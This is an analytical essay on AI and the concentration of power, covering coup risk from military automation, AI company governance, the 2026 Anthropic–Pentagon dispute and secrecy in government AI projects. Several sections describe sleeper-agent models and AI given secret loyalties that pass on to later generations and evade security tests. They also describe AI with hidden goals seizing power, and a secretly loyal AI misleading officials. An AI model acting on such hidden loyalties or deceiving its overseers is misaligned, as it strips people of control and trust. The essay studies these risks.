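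In October 2026 Trump created an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the agency that manages the federal workforce, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says that the commission's chairman will lead it with Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its announced job is to coordinate federal AI policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. The week before, Trump said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself.

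None of this amounts to singular loyalty. Presidents often create task forces that report to the White House, and coordinating policy does not give this one any control over weapons or police. The fear is that records linked to find fraud or deport immigrants could later be used to identify the president's critics. AI would make those records easy to search, much as Amodei fears it could do with recorded conversations. A small group close to the president that brings together intelligence, military technology and federal hiring might also be well placed to decide whose instructions government AI follows. These are reasons to ask who can inspect the systems, not evidence that anyone is planning a coup. The tax records case is mildly reassuring, because a judge could still stop an agency after an official's resignation had failed to do so.

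### Reasons for doubt

A coup does not require a fully automated army, so slow military automation would not rule one out. Armies are cautious about new weapons, and Forethought agrees that full automation will not happen overnight. But Yoon deployed about 1,580 troops, or about 0.3% of armed forces of roughly half a million. A leader could attempt something similar with one robotic brigade, provided that the rest of the army stayed out of it.

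As long as most soldiers are human, they provide some protection against a coup because they might fight back, especially if they could talk to one another and learn that the coup lacked support. The AI race would reduce this protection, since a government that fears falling behind China has a reason to automate its military quickly and to dismiss the risk of a coup as speculation.

Another objection is that AI may refuse unlawful orders, which is possible if its makers train it to. Forethought notes that militaries have so far designed their AI to follow instructions and left human operators to make sure the instructions are legal. To prevent a coup, an autonomous system would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was lawful, which officers may reasonably not want in a war. A leader could also use AI to write plausible legal justifications for each order. Designing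 systems that refuse in the right cases is a separate technical and legal problem. Who gets to set the limits was at issue in the Pentagon's contract demands to Anthropic in 2026.

Finally, a leader who hands military force to AI might lose control of it. Forethought describes a coup that succeeds for a while, until AI systems with hidden goals take power from the person who launched it. Democracy would be lost whether the leader or the AI systems ended up in power. The risk of losing control ought to deter a rational leader, but only one who knows about it, and these systems would appear obedient until they acted.

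The leader would also depend on the engineers who built the AI. They could train it to obey someone else, and the leader might have no way of finding out.

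## Could the company that builds the leading AI escape democratic control?

The other two developments that worry Forethought, secret loyalty and exclusive access to the strongest models, could give the head of an AI company a route to power. Both would be easier to achieve once AI did most of the work of building AI.

### Secret loyalty

An AI system has a secret loyalty if its makers have deliberately given it a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy, who seems to serve one employer while working for another. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign agent could arrange a secret loyalty, but a chief executive would have the best opportunity.

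Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In April 2025 Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. At that time, hiding a loyalty in a well-known model would also have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed.

If AI did the engineering, there might be no colleagues to notice. A loyalty could then spread in steps:

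1. A company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers decide that this would hurt productivity.
2. The chief executive tells this AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive.
3. That generation helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. The army buys robots that run on a later generation, which behaves perfectly in every security test.
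5. The chief executive orders the robots to stage a coup.

The army could test the robots carefully and still be too late, because the important step would have happened inside the company several generations earlier. If the company were far ahead of its rivals, it might also be the only organization able to check its own products.

This plan would be hard to carry out. The loyalty would have to survive every later round of training, and the plotter could not test this by rehearsing the coup. Detection methods will also improve, as Forethought accepts. But auditors may have weaker AI than the company or no access to its training data, which would make those methods less useful.

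### Exclusive access

Company insiders with much better AI than everyone else could also seize power without selling the army anything. Forethought suggests that they could hack the army's own robots, or design new weapons and build a private force without human workers who might report it. Better AI advice could also help them in ordinary politics, as it could help a president.

Forethought estimates that an AI company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies of human-level AI by 2030 if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The copies may well need more computation than that, but even a thousandth of that workforce would be larger than any company's today.

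Today many people inside AI companies use the latest models months before the public does, often in versions with few safeguards, because their research requires it. If companies restrict access to dangerous models, as Hadshar expects, many employees could lose access too. The chief executive could still demand unmonitored access, perhaps by arguing that monitoring wastes time or creates legal risk.

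### How automated research makes both easier

AI already does a lot of the work at the leading companies. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

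Employees still direct and check most of this work, so anyone who wanted to insert a secret loyalty would have to get it past them. But the share of work that people lead is shrinking quickly, and companies have commercial reasons to let it shrink further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as getting AI to improve itself. According to his summary, Anthropic's position is that it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

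Automated research also widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it. At the old pace of progress, the public would be six months behind. If progress were twice as fast, the same delay would put the public behind by what used to be a year of progress, and if it were ten times as fast, by what used to be five years.

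METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers speed up.

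If all the companies accelerate together, the leader's advantage over its rivals may not grow, even though the public falls further behind. The danger comes when one company automates its research well before the others. Forethought adds that a company with a temporary lead could extend it by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them.

### Who can overrule a chief executive?

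In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled the for-profit company that built OpenAI's models. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part because of concerns about safety (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took Altman back. The directors who had worried about safety lost their seats.

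The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. If AI had been doing most of the work, the staff's threat to leave would have mattered much less. The result would have depended on whether the AI followed instructions from the board or from Altman, so automation could make a chief executive either easier or harder to remove.

In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School, who wrote a paper with Idan Reiter on such arrangements, told Gioino that the directors are not really more constrained than they were in 2023. Gioino writes that Altman chose the company's current board, and that nearly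 every Foundation director also sits on it.

State attorneys general require the Foundation to focus on safety and security. They are the only people in this arrangement who are elected by voters. But if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, Fried would not be surprised if the company asked them to change the terms.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the trust's design as the company's lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They can request information from the company, though it may withhold some, and they get advance notice of certain major decisions.

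The company sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, 2026, and raised more than $81 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before the sale, created a separate source of control for its seven founders:

| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
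| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% in total | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |

The founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. Amodei had about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The Class F share lets the founders decide nearly everything that shareholders vote on, including who fills the board seats that the trust does not control. Two limits on the share prevent Amodei from controlling the company alone. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon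 Musk*, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders if most of the founders cannot agree, and the share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days.

The trust can choose four of the board's seven directors, enough to outvote Dario Amodei, the chief executive. But one of its seats was empty in early October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Most companies on the same stock exchange have to fill that committee with independent members, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. According to the filing, the trustees also have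 no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Outsiders could not easily check the rules for removing them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says that Anthropic had not disclosed the terms under which the trust operates.

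Fried considers it an advantage that a supermajority of investors could end Anthropic's trust. He contrasts the trust with the board of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors whom it could not easily dismiss. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the license of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold Unilever investments in protest, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli firm permanent rights. Like OpenAI's board, the directors ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. Fried thinks Anthropic's trustees will avoid this because they know investors could end the trust.

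But he said this in June, before Anthropic disclosed the founders' share. Public shareholders can no longer outvote the founders. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders are now best placed to remove the trust that is supposed to supervise them.

At most other companies, founders face even less resistance. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have at Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, which usually keeps control with the founders. Fried and Reiter report that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not set up anything like Anthropic's trust when they left OpenAI to start their own AI companies.

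All these arrangements concern who controls the company on behalf of its mission or its investors. Even a trust that worked perfectly would consist of five people who choose their own successors. They might use superintelligence more responsibly than a lone chief executive, but citizens could not vote them out.

### The November 2026 statement

The day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments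 to pause unilaterally.

More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They disagree about much else. Nate Soares, whose institute has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of developing AI as fast as possible, and the constitutional scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. A few signatories run AI companies and might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered.

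The statement is three sentences long and gives no detailed evidence. The signatories acknowledge that their charge of racing also applies to OpenAI and others, but they single out Anthropic because it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

Anthropic's founders believe that a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, as Morley and colleagues explained in 2023. On Mowshowitz's reading, the 2026 filing commits the company to admitting outside evaluators even if nobody else does, but treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together. The same reasoning makes countries race. It is a fair answer to the complaint that Anthropic does not stop by itself, but a weaker answer to the complaint about power, since it gives no reason why the public should want this company, or any company, to control the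 result.

### Could the state take back control?

A company has no army, police or courts. Governments can tax it, regulate it, break it up or seize it, and police can arrest its chief executive. Its data centers need land, electricity and chips that others provide. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the company depends heavily on suppliers whom a government could order to stop. Officials can also apply pressure without using force. Unilever gave way within about a year, although the states that sold their investments in it had held less than $1 billion.

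Disclosure law has also done some good. Investors learned the details of the founders' special share because Anthropic had to describe it before selling stock.

But each of these powers has limits. Shareholder pressure worked on Unilever because its managers had to care about the share price, whereas Anthropic told buyers of its Class A shares that they generally could not change the outcome of a vote. The government also needs legal authority to seize a company. President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Congress could authorize the seizure of an AI company, but that would take time, and the company could lobby against it in the meantime. Taking over the offices and data centers would also achieve little if the company's models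 were secretly loyal to the former chief executive.

A company could escape much democratic control through lobbying alone. A law that requires expensive safety tests might protect the public, keep small competitors out of the market, or do both. When a company lobbies for such a law, outsiders find it hard to tell which purpose it has in mind, and legislators may have to ask the company's own experts what the tests should be.

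The government's dependence on the company could matter more. If government offices used one company's AI to draft rules, defend their networks and analyze intelligence, they could not quickly do without it. Forethought points out that a secretly loyal AI could also give officials misleading advice while doing its best work for whoever it really served. Even if the AI were honest, officials would still rely on the company to tell them what its unreleased models can do. A government that bought from several suppliers would be in a much better position, as long as the suppliers were about equally good.

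For now, the state is clearly stronger than any AI company. A chief executive who tried to overthrow the US government in 2026 would fail, because people still do the fighting and most of the supervising. To succeed, a company would need a long lead over every rival, few human employees left to object, and army machines that already obeyed it or that it could hack. The state could become dependent on a company and subordinate to it under much weaker conditions. Officials would still pass laws about AI and tax the company, but they could rarely refuse it something it really wanted.

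The president and the company might also find it easier to cooperate. The president could protect the company from regulators and competitors, and the company could supply AI that put the president's wishes first. But they would have to agree on terms, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over which of them should set the limits on military use of Anthropic's AI.

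## What did the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that act without human control. The government then tried to cut the company off from all federal agencies and defense contractors.

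### How the talks broke down

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for the two prohibited purposes. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's lawsuit in a federal trial court in San Francisco, found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

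In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a problem that better technology might solve. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. A Pentagon spokesman said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier setting limits on how it used AI.

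On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Lin later noted that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

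Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, but he gave the Pentagon itself six months to switch. Days later the Pentagon was reportedly still using Claude in the war against Iran (Gates, 2026, *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic*).

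Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington.

### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under the newer one to a single court.

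| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who heard Anthropic's challenge | Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
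| Result | Lin struck down the designation on August 27 | The court upheld it by 2 to 1 on September 25 |

The wording explains part of the split. Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared attacks through global technology suppliers, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The phrase "any person" covers an American company more easily.

The judges also considered different periods. In April the D.C. Circuit had asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker, while Lin was mostly concerned with what happens after delivery. Michael had warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose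 workings are opaque.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to what happens before delivery. The court found that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both courts could be right about this, because a company with no remote switch can still deliver a model that refuses some tasks.

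Lin and the D.C. Circuit also read the same incidents differently. In 2025, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned that use, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

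The two courts disagreed most about motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Lin held that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. She pointed out that the limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling the company a risk, and that Hegseth first threatened the label after newspapers had reported the dispute. The government also told her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, a supposed risk that signing the contract would not have removed.

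Lin had more evidence of retaliation to consider, because her case also covered Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision about what the Pentagon buys, and it deferred more to the officials who made it. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

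Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Critics of the ruling have also focused on the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The technology trade group CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk.

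On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says they will probably agree, since the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

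### What other companies accepted

Hegseth's January order applied to every company selling AI to the Pentagon, and he told Amodei that none of the others had raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified network.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI's agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles "in law and policy". If the contract only restates current law and policy, its limits will loosen whenever they do. Anthropic wanted limits that sound similar but would apply even where the law allowed more. Amodei told his employees that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just taken Anthropic's place. Gates reports that at least 1.5 million people stopped using ChatGPT and that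 Altman spent the following weekend updating the deal.

One company's refusal did little to limit what the government could do. The Pentagon had a replacement the same day and was still using Claude. Refusal would matter much more if all the leading companies refused, but then a handful of executives would be making national policy.

### Was the government punishing a critic or defending its authority?

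Anthropic's supporters think the executive branch punished a company for refusing to supply tools of domestic surveillance. Their best evidence is that the punishment went far beyond ending a contract. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin stressed that it was free to switch. But Hegseth's ban could have destroyed the company. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that Claude runs in data centers owned by Amazon and Google, both defense contractors. If they had dropped Anthropic, Claude would have gone offline.

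However, there is no evidence that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance of Americans. It denied wanting to do that, and said it wanted to be free to use the AI for any lawful purpose. So the dispute is much better evidence that the administration will use its power against a company that defies it than of what the administration meant to do with the AI.

The government's supporters think elected leaders should not let a vendor set military policy. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer says a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

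This is a strong argument, and people who distrust AI companies should take it seriously. Nobody elected Amodei, and voters cannot remove Anthropic's founders or trustees. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help defend an ally. Many people who were glad that Anthropic stood up to Trump would feel differently if a company they disliked did the same to a president they had voted for.

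But the argument depends heavily on what counts as "lawful". The executive's own lawyers usually decide that first, often in secret, and the law may not yet cover what AI can do. Amodei, for example, reads the Constitution as allowing a government to record and analyze every public conversation.

Thayer's argument also justifies the government's decision to stop buying from Anthropic, but not its ban on other companies dealing with Anthropic. Government lawyers did not defend the ban as Hegseth had announced it. They told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

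### Should Congress set the limits?

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that neither officials nor courts should settle these questions. Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, agrees with Lin, who wrote in March that her court could not decide how the government may use AI for surveillance or weapons. Huddleston thinks the Constitution gives that job to Congress, and she proposes that it should:

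- restrict how agencies can use the data they already hold, so that one agency cannot misuse what another collected for a legitimate purpose
- stop the government from buying data in bulk from brokers when it could not otherwise obtain it
- reform surveillance programs such as Section 702, which covers the communications of foreigners abroad but also sweeps in Americans' messages
- require warrants or similar approval before police and other agencies use certain technologies.

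She wants an accountable human involved in any decision to kill, without a broad ban on military AI. The 2025 defense authorization act set a precedent by including language to preserve human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

A law would solve several problems with Anthropic's contract. It would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching to OpenAI, and voters could change it by electing a different Congress. That should satisfy Thayer, who wants the people most accountable to the public to set the terms.

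Such a law would be hard to pass and to enforce. A president who wants more freedom can veto a bill, and a secret program could break the law for years before anyone found out. Until Congress acts, a contract may be the only written limit that goes beyond existing law. Anthropic's refusal seems easier to defend as a stopgap than as a permanent arrangement.

### How well did the checks work?

Judge Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Five months later she ruled that the president and the defense secretary had broken the law. A company that defied the president got a fair hearing and survived, which is evidence that some checks on the executive still work.

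Anthropic was unusually well placed to get that result. It could afford years of litigation, and its supporters in the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, a former defense secretary, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Ordinary people under unlawful surveillance would not have that money or support, and they might never learn that they had grounds to sue.

The courts were also slower than the Pentagon. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, and the deadline passed about three weeks before the court ruled. Anthropic's August victory before Lin changed little at the Pentagon. Michael said that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.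 He was relying on a designation that still stood under the 2018 law.

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, it may matter more for future military AI than for Anthropic. One proposed protection against a coup is to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. The court did not consider systems like that, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses. But it accepted that restrictions trained into a model can be a national-security risk when they might stop the model from doing what the Pentagon wants. A defense secretary who gave an illegal order would presumably insist that it was legal, and could describe a model that refused it as unreliable. Companies that want military contracts now have a reason not to train models to refuse illegal orders.

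## Can a secret national-security AI project answer to voters?

Americans could follow the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon because both sides argued in public. A government project to build superintelligence would do most of its work in secret, so voters could not punish officials for decisions they never heard about.

### Why a race produces secrecy

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. A country could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a lead and lose it in one theft. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a private company probably could not withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence, so the government would have to protect the project. It would guard the data centers, and researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom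 to leave.

A country that is winning also has a reason to hide how far ahead it is, because a rival that expects to lose might attack the project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) mentions a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, as one way China might try to slow the United States down. An AI system might also make discoveries that are dangerous to publish, such as a flaw in the encryption that banks use, which thieves could exploit before the banks fixed it.

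These are good reasons to hide weights, training methods and specific flaws, but much weaker reasons to hide whose orders the system obeys or what officials use it for at home. However, the fear of attack also gives a government a reason to hide how capable its models are, which is what Congress and voters would most need to know.

Secrecy may also start before a government orders it. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, describes how physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing work on uranium fission well before the army took over the research. AI companies now similarly withhold many of their methods.

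### What the proposals expect

Aschenbrenner expected the government's AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps working for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He trusts courts, laws and norms to restrain any American government. For this project he also relies on a clear chain of command and on Congress, which would probably have to be involved because the project would cost trillions of dollars. He would like the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, and he hopes allied governments would provide another check.

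In November 2024, the first of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 32 recommendations was a Manhattan Project-like AGI program, MeriTalk reported. The commission asked Congress to establish the program, which would require a vote, but also to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" (*U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, 2024). Congress controls agencies largely by deciding each year whether to keep funding them, so multiyear contracts would weaken that control while the technology was changing fastest.

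*America's Superintelligence Project* proposes safeguards modeled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The nuclear chain of command stops a rogue general from launching a weapon, but the president can order a launch without the consent of Congress, the courts or the cabinet. A similar arrangement for AI would protect the country from a disloyal engineer but would not check the president.

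### How much Congress knew about the atomic bomb

According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, only seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was, and congressional leaders secretly passed $800 million for it. Patterson (1945), a memo by the under secretary of war, describes how the money came from funds for the Army Corps of Engineers and for speeding up war production. When the army needed more, its witnesses told a House subcommittee about the project "in a general way", in closed sessions and off the record. Congressional leaders told other members that the spending was part of the war effort and beyond question, according to the National Constitution Center.

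One senator, Harry Truman, did ask about the project's unexplained costs while leading an investigation into waste in war spending, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman became vice president in January 1945, and President Franklin Roosevelt still did not tell him about the bomb. He learned of it only after Roosevelt died on April 12, and got a full briefing about two weeks later. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), written for that briefing, contains an early version of the argument for racing, that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, "its future will be much safer". Less than four months after becoming president, Truman announced the destruction of Hiroshima, and most Americans heard of the project for the first time.

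The Manhattan Project's secrecy hid the bomb from Americans better than from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, was passing its secrets to the Soviet Union, so Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than the American vice president did. The project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood, 2014). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted secrecy partly to keep it from people who might interfere with it, such as Congress. Robert Norris's biography of Groves, *Racing for the Bomb* (2002), reproduces a list of his aims for secrecy that includes this one.

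Secrecy also kept Congress from asking whether the project still served its purpose. The United States had started it largely because it feared Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left for that reason. The project went on, and most members of Congress did not know there was anything to debate. A secret AI project could likewise continue if China turned out to be much further behind than officials had thought.

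Still, an elected president authorized the Manhattan Project, the army obeyed him, and leaders of both parties knew about it. An AI project costing trillions of dollars would also be much harder to hide in a budget. Patterson pointed out that members of Congress had heard a good deal about the Manhattan Project from their constituents, since about 120,000 people were working on it. The public would see an AI project's data centers and know that it existed, but only a few hundred researchers might know what the AI could do, and they would be constantly monitored.

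### Civilian control after the war

In October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass a bill giving sweeping powers to a new atomic commission. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Many of the project's scientists objected to the bill, partly because they feared the army would stay in charge.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress passed instead, gave control of atomic weapons to five civilian commissioners confirmed by the Senate. They had to keep a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed". The law also created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons. This information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, inside or outside government, until the commission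 released it.

The law made a difference. In April 1947 the new commissioners told Truman that the country had very few usable bombs, which he had not known. A permanent committee with its own staff was also a great improvement over relying on a few leaders who had promised to keep quiet.

But Congress had written the 1946 act without knowing that Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had secretly signed the Quebec Agreement in 1943, under which neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. The act cut off nearly all sharing of atomic information with Britain, and the joint committee found out about the agreement only in 1947. Aschenbrenner suggests the Quebec Agreement as a model for a coalition of democracies that would help check American power over superintelligence. The agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, but Congress was not told about it.

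The committee also could not tell voters most of what it knew. Citizens had to trust 18 legislators, who gradually became some of the strongest supporters of the programs they oversaw. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

Robert Dahl, a political theorist at Yale, concluded in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had never really had democratic control over these weapons. They had left the decisions to a small group of supposed experts, which Dahl called guardianship, after the rulers in Plato's *Republic*. He argued that expertise could not justify this, because choosing which cities to threaten or how many deaths to risk is a moral decision, and physicists and generals have no special authority on moral questions. Even the technical advice rested on guesses, since nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

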